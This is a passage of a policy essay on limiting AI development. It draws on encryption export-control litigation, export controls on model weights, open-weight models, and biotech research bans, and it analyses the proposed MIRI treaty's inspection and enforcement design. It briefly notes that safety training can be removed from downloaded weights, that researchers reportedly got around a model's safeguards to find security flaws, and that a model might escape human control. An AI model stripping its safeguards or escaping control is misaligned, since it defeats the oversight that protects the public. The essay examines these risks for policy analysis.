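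The weak ciphers also outlasted the law. Web servers and browsers kept the old export settings for compatibility, usually without their owners' knowledge. In 2015 researchers described two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which someone who controlled the connection could make both ends use the 512-bit public keys that the export rules had once required. (Public keys need to be much longer than the keys in the table for the same strength.) For FREAK, breaking such a key took about seven hours and roughly $100 of rented computing. Logjam took a week of preparation, and then about a minute for each connection. Many American websites were vulnerable, although the rules were meant to weaken only foreigners' security. A government that now required a hidden weakness or an override in AI systems should expect it to remain in old equipment for many years.

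### Code as speech

While the government was loosening the rules, two academics challenged them in court. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish it as an academic paper and as source code, the human-readable form of a program. The code filled fewer than four printed pages, and he later added instructions in English. The State Department told him that he needed a munitions licence for all of it, then conceded that the paper was exempt. Snuffle was partly a protest against the rules, which did not cover hash functions, a way of condensing data into a short fingerprint. Bernstein showed that a few lines of code could turn almost any hash function into a cipher.

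Bernstein sued in 1995 under the American constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit appeal judges ruled in his favour. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and that code does not lose its protection because a computer can also use it. The licensing system was therefore a prior restraint, meaning that people needed permission before they could speak, which American courts rarely accept. It also lacked safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide a case or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review the result.

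The majority stressed its ruling was narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it left open the status of object code, the version that a computer runs directly. The third judge, Thomas Nelson, dissented. He thought exporting encryption code was more like conduct than speech, because nearly everyone who wanted the code wanted to use it for encryption.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling less than five months later, in September 1999, so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government then relaxed the rules, and the rehearing never took place. At a later hearing, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several of the remaining provisions. The trial judge relied on those promises and dismissed the case without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional (Bernstein, 2003, *Crypto Case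 on Indefinite Hold*). *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) describes this as a government strategy of improving the rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down.

Lawyers often cite *Bernstein* for the principle that code is speech, but it is not a binding precedent. The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is binding in four states. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The judges unanimously held that the First Amendment protects source code. They also held that courts must consider what the code does when deciding how far the government may restrict it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would directly reduce them. The judges did not apply this test, but sent the case back to the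 lower court to consider the government's new export rules.

Film studios sued a magazine for posting a program that unlocked DVDs. In 2001, appeal judges in New York agreed that code can be speech but still upheld an order to take the program down, because the order targeted what the program did.

In an older case, *United States v. Progressive*, a federal judge in Wisconsin ordered a magazine in March 1979 not to publish an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had used public sources and interviews, but the Atomic Energy Act treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The judge reasoned that a later court could correct the mistake if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war. After a newspaper printed a letter containing much the same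 information in September, the government dropped the case and the magazine published the article. No appeals court ruled on the order.

*Progressive* shows that an American judge may forbid publication when the possible harm is large enough. Such an order is fragile, though, since one other publisher was enough to defeat this one. In *Bernstein* the government did not argue that encryption was dangerous in this way. The Ninth Circuit noted that the government would have had to prove "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

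### Training, weights and methods

A limit on AI could restrict training a model, publishing its weights, or publishing the methods used to make it. American courts would probably treat these restrictions differently.

Training has the weakest claim to be speech, because it consists of arithmetic on chips and nobody reads most of the numbers it produces. In *Bernstein* the majority distinguished the encryption rules from laws that apply to everyone and give officials little chance to censor, such as a requirement to get a building permit. A limit in FLOP looks more like the building permit requirement, because it applies regardless of what the model will write. Opponents could reply that companies train language models to produce text, and that a limit on the size of printing presses would restrict speech.

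If judges accepted that reply, they would probably ask the questions in *Junger*. Preventing a catastrophe is an important enough aim, but the government would have difficulty proving that the harm is more than conjecture, since nobody has observed a superintelligence and the estimates of the risk are experts' opinions. The government would do better to rely on dangers it can demonstrate, such as models that break into computers. Courts also ask whether a rule restricts much more speech than necessary, so a licensing threshold near the most capable models would be easier to defend than a ban that also covers models everybody considers harmless.

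Publishing weights is the hardest of the three to classify. The main reason for protecting source code was that people write it for others to read, and nobody can read a hundred billion weights. Weights resemble object code in this way, and the *Bernstein* majority did not decide whether the First Amendment protects object code. But the First Amendment does protect films, even though nobody can read the bits in a digital film. Researchers also publish weights so that others can study and build on them, as is ordinary in scientific exchange.

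Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and argues that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections anyway. Judging by *Bernstein*, a court would probably look for clear criteria, a short deadline, quick review by a judge, and perhaps a duty on the government to go to court and justify each refusal. These safeguards would be a small burden compared with having the whole law struck down. But the regulator would need enough staff to meet the deadline. If it missed the deadline and a dangerous model's weights went online, they could not be recovered even if a court later ruled for the government.

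Methods have the best claim to First Amendment protection. Even the State Department conceded that Bernstein could publish his paper, and the majority in his case wrote that attempts to stop the flow of scientific ideas "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment". *Progressive* would be the government's best precedent, but it fits badly because a paper that makes training three times cheaper does no immediate damage. Somebody still has to buy the chips and train the model. A government might therefore do better to restrict certain experiments than to censor the papers that describe them, though restricting experiments raises its own problems.

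All of this is American law. European courts also protect scientific publication, but they weigh it more openly against national security. In Britain, judges cannot strike down an act of Parliament.

### Export controls on weights

The United States first tried to control model weights in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* required a licence to export the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) if its training had taken at least 10^26 operations. The rule also made it a warning sign for cloud companies if a customer headquartered in certain countries, or with a parent company there, wanted help training such a model.

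The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated explicitly that the rule did nothing to stop publication. A company might need a licence to send a file to one data centre abroad, yet it could legally post the same file online. Americans in the 1990s could similarly export code printed in a book but not the same code on a disk. This gap in the rule mattered little at the time because the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had used less compute than the threshold.

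Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Officials had still not rescinded it a year later, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the office that audits the government for Congress. The control on weights therefore remained legally in effect but unenforced. According to Anthropic, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below the threshold, so the control would not have covered them even if it had been enforced.

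The same administration went further than its predecessor on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use its Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit unknown security flaws. Anthropic could not identify foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports.

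The legal basis for the letter was doubtful. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown also notes that the letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied to every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Officials had also published no criteria that other companies could use to predict whether their models would be restricted, a fault the judges had found in the encryption rules.

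In practice, however, the order worked at once. The weights were on machines that Anthropic controlled, so the company could end everyone's access in a day. A similar order could not have ended access to a model whose weights were already public.

### Models that anyone can download

Many of the more capable models are now public in this way. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the leading ones, all of them Chinese. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. The estimate covers only hacking, which is one of the abilities that worry governments most.

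Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train them further and remove most of that behaviour. Running even a very large model doesn't take many chips. A trillion weights at 8 bits each take up a terabyte of memory, and sixteen H100s together have about 1.3 terabytes. The MIRI draft treaty would leave a group of that size unmonitored.

Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A government could still order websites to stop offering the model and forbid cloud companies to run it. Most businesses would comply, which would greatly reduce ordinary use. These orders would do much less to stop a criminal group or foreign government that had saved a copy,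 just as the investigation of Zimmermann did not remove PGP from computers abroad.

Restricting publication also has powerful opponents. In July 2026 the Trump administration considered limits on open-weight models. Nvidia organised an open letter against the idea, and much of the AI industry signed it. Masnick (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google joined a few days later, while Anthropic did not. Anthropic said it opposed a ban, but Masnick, a critic of such limits, argues that the restrictions it wanted would remove everything that makes open models good. The signatories had commercial reasons to oppose limits, but open models also have advantages, since users can run them privately, adapt them and study how they work.

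An American ban on publication would not bind Chinese developers, who publish most of the leading open models. China's government might eventually impose its own restrictions. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi Jinping called in a July speech for openness and sharing, but also for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance the two.

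### Stopping a model before it exists

Critics of AI limits often cite the encryption controls as proof that governments cannot restrict software. Supporters can answer that training a large AI model takes far more resources than writing encryption software. One programmer produced PGP, and no police force could have found everyone able to do the same. Training a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would take four thousand H100s about a year. Officials in the 1990s were trying to stop people from copying software that already existed, whereas a limit on training compute lets officials act before there is a finished model to copy, while the developer still needs a large, visible building full of chips.

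Encryption was also mainly defensive. It protected people from thieves and spies, and online shops and banks could not have operated safely without it. When the controls ended, police and intelligence agencies lost some of their ability to read messages, but society as a whole probably became safer. A model that could escape human control would be different, because even one copy might be too dangerous to allow. This is a strong reason to try harder than governments did with encryption, but it doesn't make the restriction easier to enforce.

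The argument about cost is more important, and it is right about new frontier models, but it is weaker for anything people can build from weights already online. Turning a small open model into a good reasoner takes very little compute, as DeepSeek's distilled models showed, and better methods let people do more with the same model. The training threshold would not cover any of this work. The gap between closed and open models also leaves little time to react. If a closed model developed a dangerous ability and the government took a year to respond, people might already have been able to download open models with the same ability for several months.

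## Restricting research, with lessons from biotechnology

A limit on training compute leaves people free to find better ways of using the compute they are allowed. Scher and colleagues therefore think the limit would fail unless governments also restricted some research. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which is the lower estimate, then two years from now sixteen H100s could do what takes 144 today.

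Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Another such jump might come with little warning. Somebody might also succeed with a different approach to AI that doesn't need many chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window*, a later MIRI paper, that governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months.

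### What the draft treaty would forbid

The MIRI draft restricts four kinds of research:

- methods of training general-purpose AI that would make it much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods of training outside monitored facilities, or of evading the compute thresholds
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would decide which projects in these areas to ban and which to allow under monitoring, and it could change the definitions later. Countries could not let anyone fund, host, teach or publish banned research. This would stop a company in one country from hiring a researcher in a second to run experiments on chips in a third. American courts might object to the ban on publishing. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal.

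The ban would be easiest to enforce in monitored training runs, where inspectors would already be checking that developers used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done banned research.

But researchers often test new ideas on a much smaller scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP. Both figures are below the draft's limits for monitoring, and eight H100s can perform 10^21 FLOP in about three days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

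Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A hidden team could collect promising ideas, but it would need far more chips to learn which of them work at scale, and officials would have a better chance of finding that many chips.

### Keeping track of researchers

Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands to tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. They counted 2,708 contributors named in the announcements or papers for six leading models. After allowing for companies that publish no such list, they estimated that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. Broader definitions give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and perhaps tens of millions know the basics.

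The low estimates count people who can build frontier models now. They are a weaker guide to how many people could learn to build them or might invent a different approach. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on alternatives to current methods.

Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or worked in neighbouring fields, and a researcher's home country could oversee the interview. Officials would also track where these people worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistle-blowers and their families could get asylum, and no confidentiality agreement could legally stop them from reporting a violation.

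Scher catalogues 28 ways to check compliance, some of which might be undesirable. Governments could pay whistle-blowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. AI could read all the code at a company and report only violations to inspectors. Inspectors could also test new models for gains in ability that the permitted methods don't explain. The more intrusive options include monitoring software on researchers' computers, lie detectors and sting operations.

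Barnett describes three ways such checks could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Governments could run secret programmes and keep inspectors out. And AI could do the research itself, which would make tracking people much less useful. ControlAI's British draft bill makes automated AI research a crime, but a small model that can do research would be easy to copy and hard to find. Scher sees one advantage in automation, because close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than close monitoring of people.

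### Recombinant DNA

Biologists have far more experience restricting research than computer scientists do, and their best-known success began voluntarily. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which could cause tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

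In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the pause with graded precautions.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory, from an ordinary bench to a sealed room with airlocks. They also required riskier experiments to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and prohibited a few experiments, such as cloning the genes for powerful toxins.

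*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) describes the moratorium as universally observed. No clear violation is known, but the pause lasted only about seven months. Scientists sometimes broke the later guidelines. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, admitted that it had cloned a rat insulin gene using a piece of DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team said it had destroyed the results, and it repeated the work with approved materials.

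Most scientists complied because the field was small and its leaders had given up their own experiments. A violator could not publish without revealing the violation, and few companies had money at stake. Following the guidelines was also a condition of NIH funding. Private companies were not legally required to follow them, but most did.

NIH began relaxing the guidelines in the late 1970s because the evidence was reassuring. Nobody had fallen ill from the altered bacteria, and the usual laboratory strain survived poorly in the human gut. In a sealed laboratory, NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found them far less infectious than the virus. Scientists also lobbied for looser rules, partly because they feared falling behind other countries.

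The main drawbacks of the guidelines were delay and inconvenience. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, the British biological defence site, where the attempt failed. Scientists working with the new company Genentech built the gene chemically, which the guidelines did not cover, and succeeded first.

A temporary pause on AI research would need a similar way to end. Biologists could test what they feared on mice in a sealed room. There is no agreed equivalent test for superintelligence, so a pause on AI could last much longer, and researchers would have less reason to wait. The biological guidelines have lasted nearly fifty years, and NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biological hazards.

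### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 scientists announced that they had modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between mammals. Other researchers on the virus voluntarily stopped work until early 2013 to allow time for debate, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. In October 2014, after US government laboratories had mishandled pathogens, the White House paused new federal funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a pathogen new abilities. The pause covered influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS.

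The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall called the pause "a knee-jerk reaction", Scientific American reported. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the bird flu teams, said he would comply once he knew which of his projects it affected. The pause stopped 21 projects, although NIH later let ten of them continue. In December 2017 the government issued rules for deciding whether to fund such work again. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considered the rules reasonable but wanted them strengthened.

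President Trump ordered a much broader halt in May 2025. The next month, NIH cut off such projects in "countries of concern" and in countries with weak oversight, and suspended the rest, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports 40 paused projects. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

The permanent rules followed in July 2026. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), agencies may not fund an experiment that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, weakening a vaccine against it, and re-creating an extinct pathogen. Scientists must declare in writing whether their work qualifies. If it unexpectedly does, they must stop and report it within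 24 hours. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy defines banned work by its outcome, whereas earlier rules relied on lists. Its main text prohibits the research outright, but a footnote says that possible medical benefits should be weighed. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying the policy's possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive". According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the main American society of microbiologists told reporters that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

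In mid-November 2026 the flagged projects were still paused while NIH worked out how to apply the policy, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the wait could continue into January 2027.

The MIRI draft also defines banned research by its outcome, but a researcher often can't know beforehand whether an idea will make training much cheaper. The tuberculosis projects suggest that cautious officials would stop a lot of harmless work. The draft lets researchers ask whether a project is legal, which would help if the answers came quickly.

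Funding is a bigger difference between the two fields. American officials didn't need inspectors to halt the pathogen experiments, because most of the laboratories depended on federal money. The government admits that it would need new legislation to stop privately funded work. Companies pay for most frontier AI research, so withholding grants would have little effect on it.

### Cloned people and edited babies

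Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Dozens of countries banned human reproductive cloning within a few years. The United States never passed a federal ban, but it withheld federal money, and some states passed bans. Nobody is known to have cloned a person. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced evidence.

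Bans were probably not the main reason people haven't cloned humans. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and many cloned animals died early. Infertile couples already had better options. Some bans prevented scientists from cloning embryos to obtain stem cells, but by 2007 they could make similar cells from adult skin. Human cloning is therefore weak evidence that a ban can stop something people badly want.

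Editing the genes of an embryo is easier, and some parents might want it. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to create edited babies before scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born the next year.

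Chinese guidelines forbade implanting edited human embryos but set no criminal penalty. A court in Shenzhen instead convicted He Jiankui, who had done this, of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Investigators found that his team had forged ethics documents. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

Most scientists respected the norm, partly because they shared the concern for the children. They gave up little, since couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened instead. But several foreign scientists knew what He Jiankui was planning and did not alert the authorities. Some of them disapproved but had no obvious place to report it, which supports the draft treaty's emphasis on whistle-blowers. Biologists could tolerate the failure because it affected three children,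 whereas a single violation might defeat the purpose of a ban on superintelligence.

### Mirror life

The molecules of life can be left-handed or right-handed, like gloves. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite versions. Immune systems might fail to recognise it and predators might be unable to digest it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

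In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in the journal Science that nobody should create mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that they would be safe. They thought creating them would take at least ten years. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. The American policy of July 2026 denies federal money for creating mirror organisms. Huxiu reports that no government has yet passed a law against such research and that scientists disagree about whether to ban it at this stage.

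Supporters of AI limits would like AI developers to stop before they build a dangerous system, as researchers have done with mirror bacteria. So far no one is known to be defying the call not to create these bacteria, but researchers give up very little by following it. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria. AI companies, by contrast, would have to give up the next version of their main product.

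### The Soviet weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans countries from developing or possessing biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The United States had already renounced these weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. This sacrificed little, because the country could rely on nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and was expanding its biological weapons programme when the treaty took effect. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons that used anthrax, plague and smallpox, many of them in institutes that appeared to be civilian. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials were suspicious, but they could not prove what had happened or learn the size of the programme until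 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

This history counts against one of the more hopeful arguments for a research ban. Barnett suggests that a government might struggle to recruit top AI researchers into a secret programme unnoticed, because there are so few of them. The Soviet government employed far more people in its programme than that small group, and kept the details hidden for more than fifteen years.

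Today's leading AI researchers are much better known abroad than Soviet weapons scientists were, so other countries might notice if they disappeared. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American physicists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission. But under a research ban everyone would stop publishing, so silence would no longer be evidence of a secret project. Officials would have to rely more on interviews and tracking where people worked. Pasechnik's defection is a good argument for offering asylum, although it came far too late to prevent the violation.

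### How often restraint succeeds

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected a long list of technologies that people delayed or gave up. It includes atomic-powered aircraft, weather weapons, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered. Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because a technology nobody built is easy to forget. Historians may also assume that an abandoned project was never feasible, even if its sponsors gave it up because of the risk.

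Maas is right that some cases are missing, but that doesn't show how often restraint succeeds. To estimate that, a researcher would have to list attempts at restraint without knowing how they turned out, then count the successes. The list would include failures such as the medieval Church's ban on using crossbows against Christians, and the 1899 promise not to use poison gas shells, which did not prevent gas warfare in the First World War.

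The list of successes also gets much shorter if we count only technologies that worked and that their owners badly wanted but gave up mainly because of the danger. Atomic aircraft were expensive, and missiles made them unnecessary. Bureaucratic infighting ended the Soviet internet project. Weather weapons never worked very well. Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are the best evidence, since the bomb works and many countries could have built one, but several of the countries that stopped had an ally's protection or came under heavy pressure. The nuclear powers mostly kept their weapons.

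The remaining cases show that restraint is possible, but they are too few and too different from AI to support an estimate of how likely it is. Maas does not claim they show that restraining AI would be easy or wise. He points out that many abandoned technologies faced a long, uncertain path to success with no profitable products along the way, belonged to a single institution, or repelled the public. AI has few of these features.

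### Profits and cheap experiments

The comparison with biotechnology is weakest on money and equipment. There was almost no genetic engineering industry in 1974, and the pressure to relax the rules grew as one appeared. AI companies already earn billions of dollars a year, and a better training method can be very valuable. An AI researcher may also need only a few rented chips to break the rules, while a biologist needs a laboratory, living material and often other people's cooperation.

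Supporters can reply that a ban would remove most of the reward. A company could not openly sell a model made with a forbidden method, investors would avoid the field, and researchers would risk prison for work they could not publish. The firms with the most to gain are large and well known, which makes them easier to audit than a lone enthusiast. Scher guesses on this reasoning that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

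If progress were proportional to research effort, a fall in effort to 10 per cent would mean that, at the threefold rate, the compute needed for a given capability would halve about every six years instead of every seven and a half months. This is probably too optimistic, because many researchers now duplicate one another's work and the least promising projects would stop first. If progress continued a third as fast after the tenfold cut in effort, the compute needed would still halve about every two years. Governments would gain considerable time but would still have to keep lowering the compute limit.

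The reply is most convincing for companies and ordinary researchers. It is much weaker for a government that wants the technology for its own use and can pay its scientists in secret, as the Soviet Union did. It also assumes that progress depends on people who can be deterred by the threat of prison, but a group that secretly kept a capable research model would need very few people.

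## Holding other countries to the rule

A national limit on AI training binds only developers within that country's reach. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the most advanced Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If someone then built a superintelligence that escaped human control, the country that had held back would suffer along with everyone else, so each government has to consider what its rivals will do.

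### When restraint is stable

Suppose two rival countries each decide whether to build superintelligence or hold back. The scores below are illustrative. If both hold back, each scores 3. If only one builds, it gains a decisive lead and scores 5, while the other scores 0. If both build, each pays for the race without getting ahead and scores 1. In a catastrophe, both score −10. The last column assumes a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe whether one country builds or both do.

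| Country A | Country B | Scores (A, B) if building is safe | Average scores with a 20 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Holds back | Builds | 0, 5 | −2, 2 |
| Builds | Holds back | 5, 0 | 2, −2 |
| Builds | Builds | 1, 1 | −1.2, −1.2 |

If building is safe, each country does better by building, whatever the other does. It scores 5 instead of 3 if the other doesn't build, and 1 instead of 0 if the other does. Both therefore build and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if neither had built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty without inspections or penalties would probably fail in this case, because each side would gain by breaking it.

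With a 20 per cent risk, a country that breaks a working agreement sees its payoff fall from 3 to 2, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual building is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to build does slightly better by building too. With these numbers, a country should hold back as long as it thinks there is less than about a 56 per cent chance that its rival is secretly building.

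If p is the chance of catastrophe, building alone beats mutual restraint when

5 × (1 − p) − 10 × p > 3

which is true when p is below about 13 per cent. A government that accepted the common expert estimate of 10 per cent would still be tempted to cheat. If it scored a catastrophe at −100, however, the temptation would disappear at about 2 per cent. Both governments also have to be worried. If one believes that building is safe, it will build, and the other will then have reason to follow.

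The risk of detection can make holding back the better choice even for a government that sees no danger. Suppose it believes that its rival would discover a secret project in time with probability q and would then start building too. Discovery would reduce the cheater's score from 5 to 1, so cheating scores 5 − 4q on average. That is less than the 3 it gets for holding back if q is above one half. If sanctions reduced the cheater's score to −1, any chance of discovery above one third would be enough. Heavier penalties can make up for weaker inspections if the cheater expects other countries to impose them.

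### A council of two

The MIRI draft treaty is designed to raise both the chance of detecting violations and the penalty for them. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council, because they lead in AI and no limit would work without them. The council would make policy by consensus, and either member could veto decisions by the technical body that runs inspections. The head of that body could change the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

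The most obvious objection to such a treaty is that the countries would distrust each other. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips, so their plan does not rely on either country's declarations. MIRI's *Summary* explains that any training run large enough to need monitoring would require approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Each country would also check the other with its own intelligence services, and neither could obstruct this. The inspectors would have a strong motive to search thoroughly, but they would also have a motive to steal secrets, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

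The consensus rule may be a bigger weakness. The council has to approve short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, so either country might be able to block inspections of its own sites. The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. A council of two can't copy that rule, but the treaty could deny each country a vote on inspections of its own territory.

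Other countries would join mainly to get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and to avoid being barred from buying AI chips or the equipment to make them. Being cut off is a serious threat while a few companies in a few countries control the supply. Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying a nuclear arrangement in which Taiwan, though not a party to the nuclear treaty, admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the inspection agency.

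### Sanctions and force

A country accused of a violation would have five days to respond. If the council confirmed the violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. If there was credible evidence that a country or group was trying to build superintelligence, members could restrict its trade, freeze its assets, refuse its citizens visas and appeal to the United Nations Security Council. As a last resort, they could attack the project by cyber or military means.

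The draft would allow such attacks only after members had tried everything else, except in an emergency. Members would have to publish their reasons, minimise harm to others and stop once the forbidden work stopped. The council would review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate.

Critics can object that a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe might start a war. MIRI replies that a government that understood the danger might attack a rival's project even without a treaty, and that the treaty makes an attack less likely by offering inspections, a way to settle disputes and an orderly way to leave. This reply is reasonable if the government has good evidence, but a government with poor evidence or another motive could use the treaty to justify an attack.

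Nuclear history suggests that using force against a country that breaks the rule could backfire or risk a war. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and some historians think the attack drove Iraq to begin the much larger secret programme that inspectors discovered ten years later. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon but decided against it, partly because a war could have devastated Seoul.

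A threat of force would be even less credible between the two leading members, the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons, and either could stop the council from condemning its violations. The main penalty for a violation by one would therefore be that the other resumed building, the weaker of the two penalties in the example above. If either government thought building was safe, the treaty would need inspections good enough to catch cheating more than half the time.

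A member could also leave openly, but it would have to give twelve months' notice, during which the others could make sure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. A government determined to build it would have little reason to wait, since a large data centre can exceed the treaty's training limit within hours, although building superintelligence might take many more experiments. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter plan that would dismantle the world's AI chips and the factories that make them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they hope that good inspections and a willingness to act will make up for the shorter warning.

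### The nuclear bargain

The draft's closest model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970 and which its members extended indefinitely in 1995. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, these countries have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members, including the five nuclear-weapon states, promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. More than fifty years later, all five still have nuclear weapons, and many of the other members complain that the five have not kept their side of the bargain.

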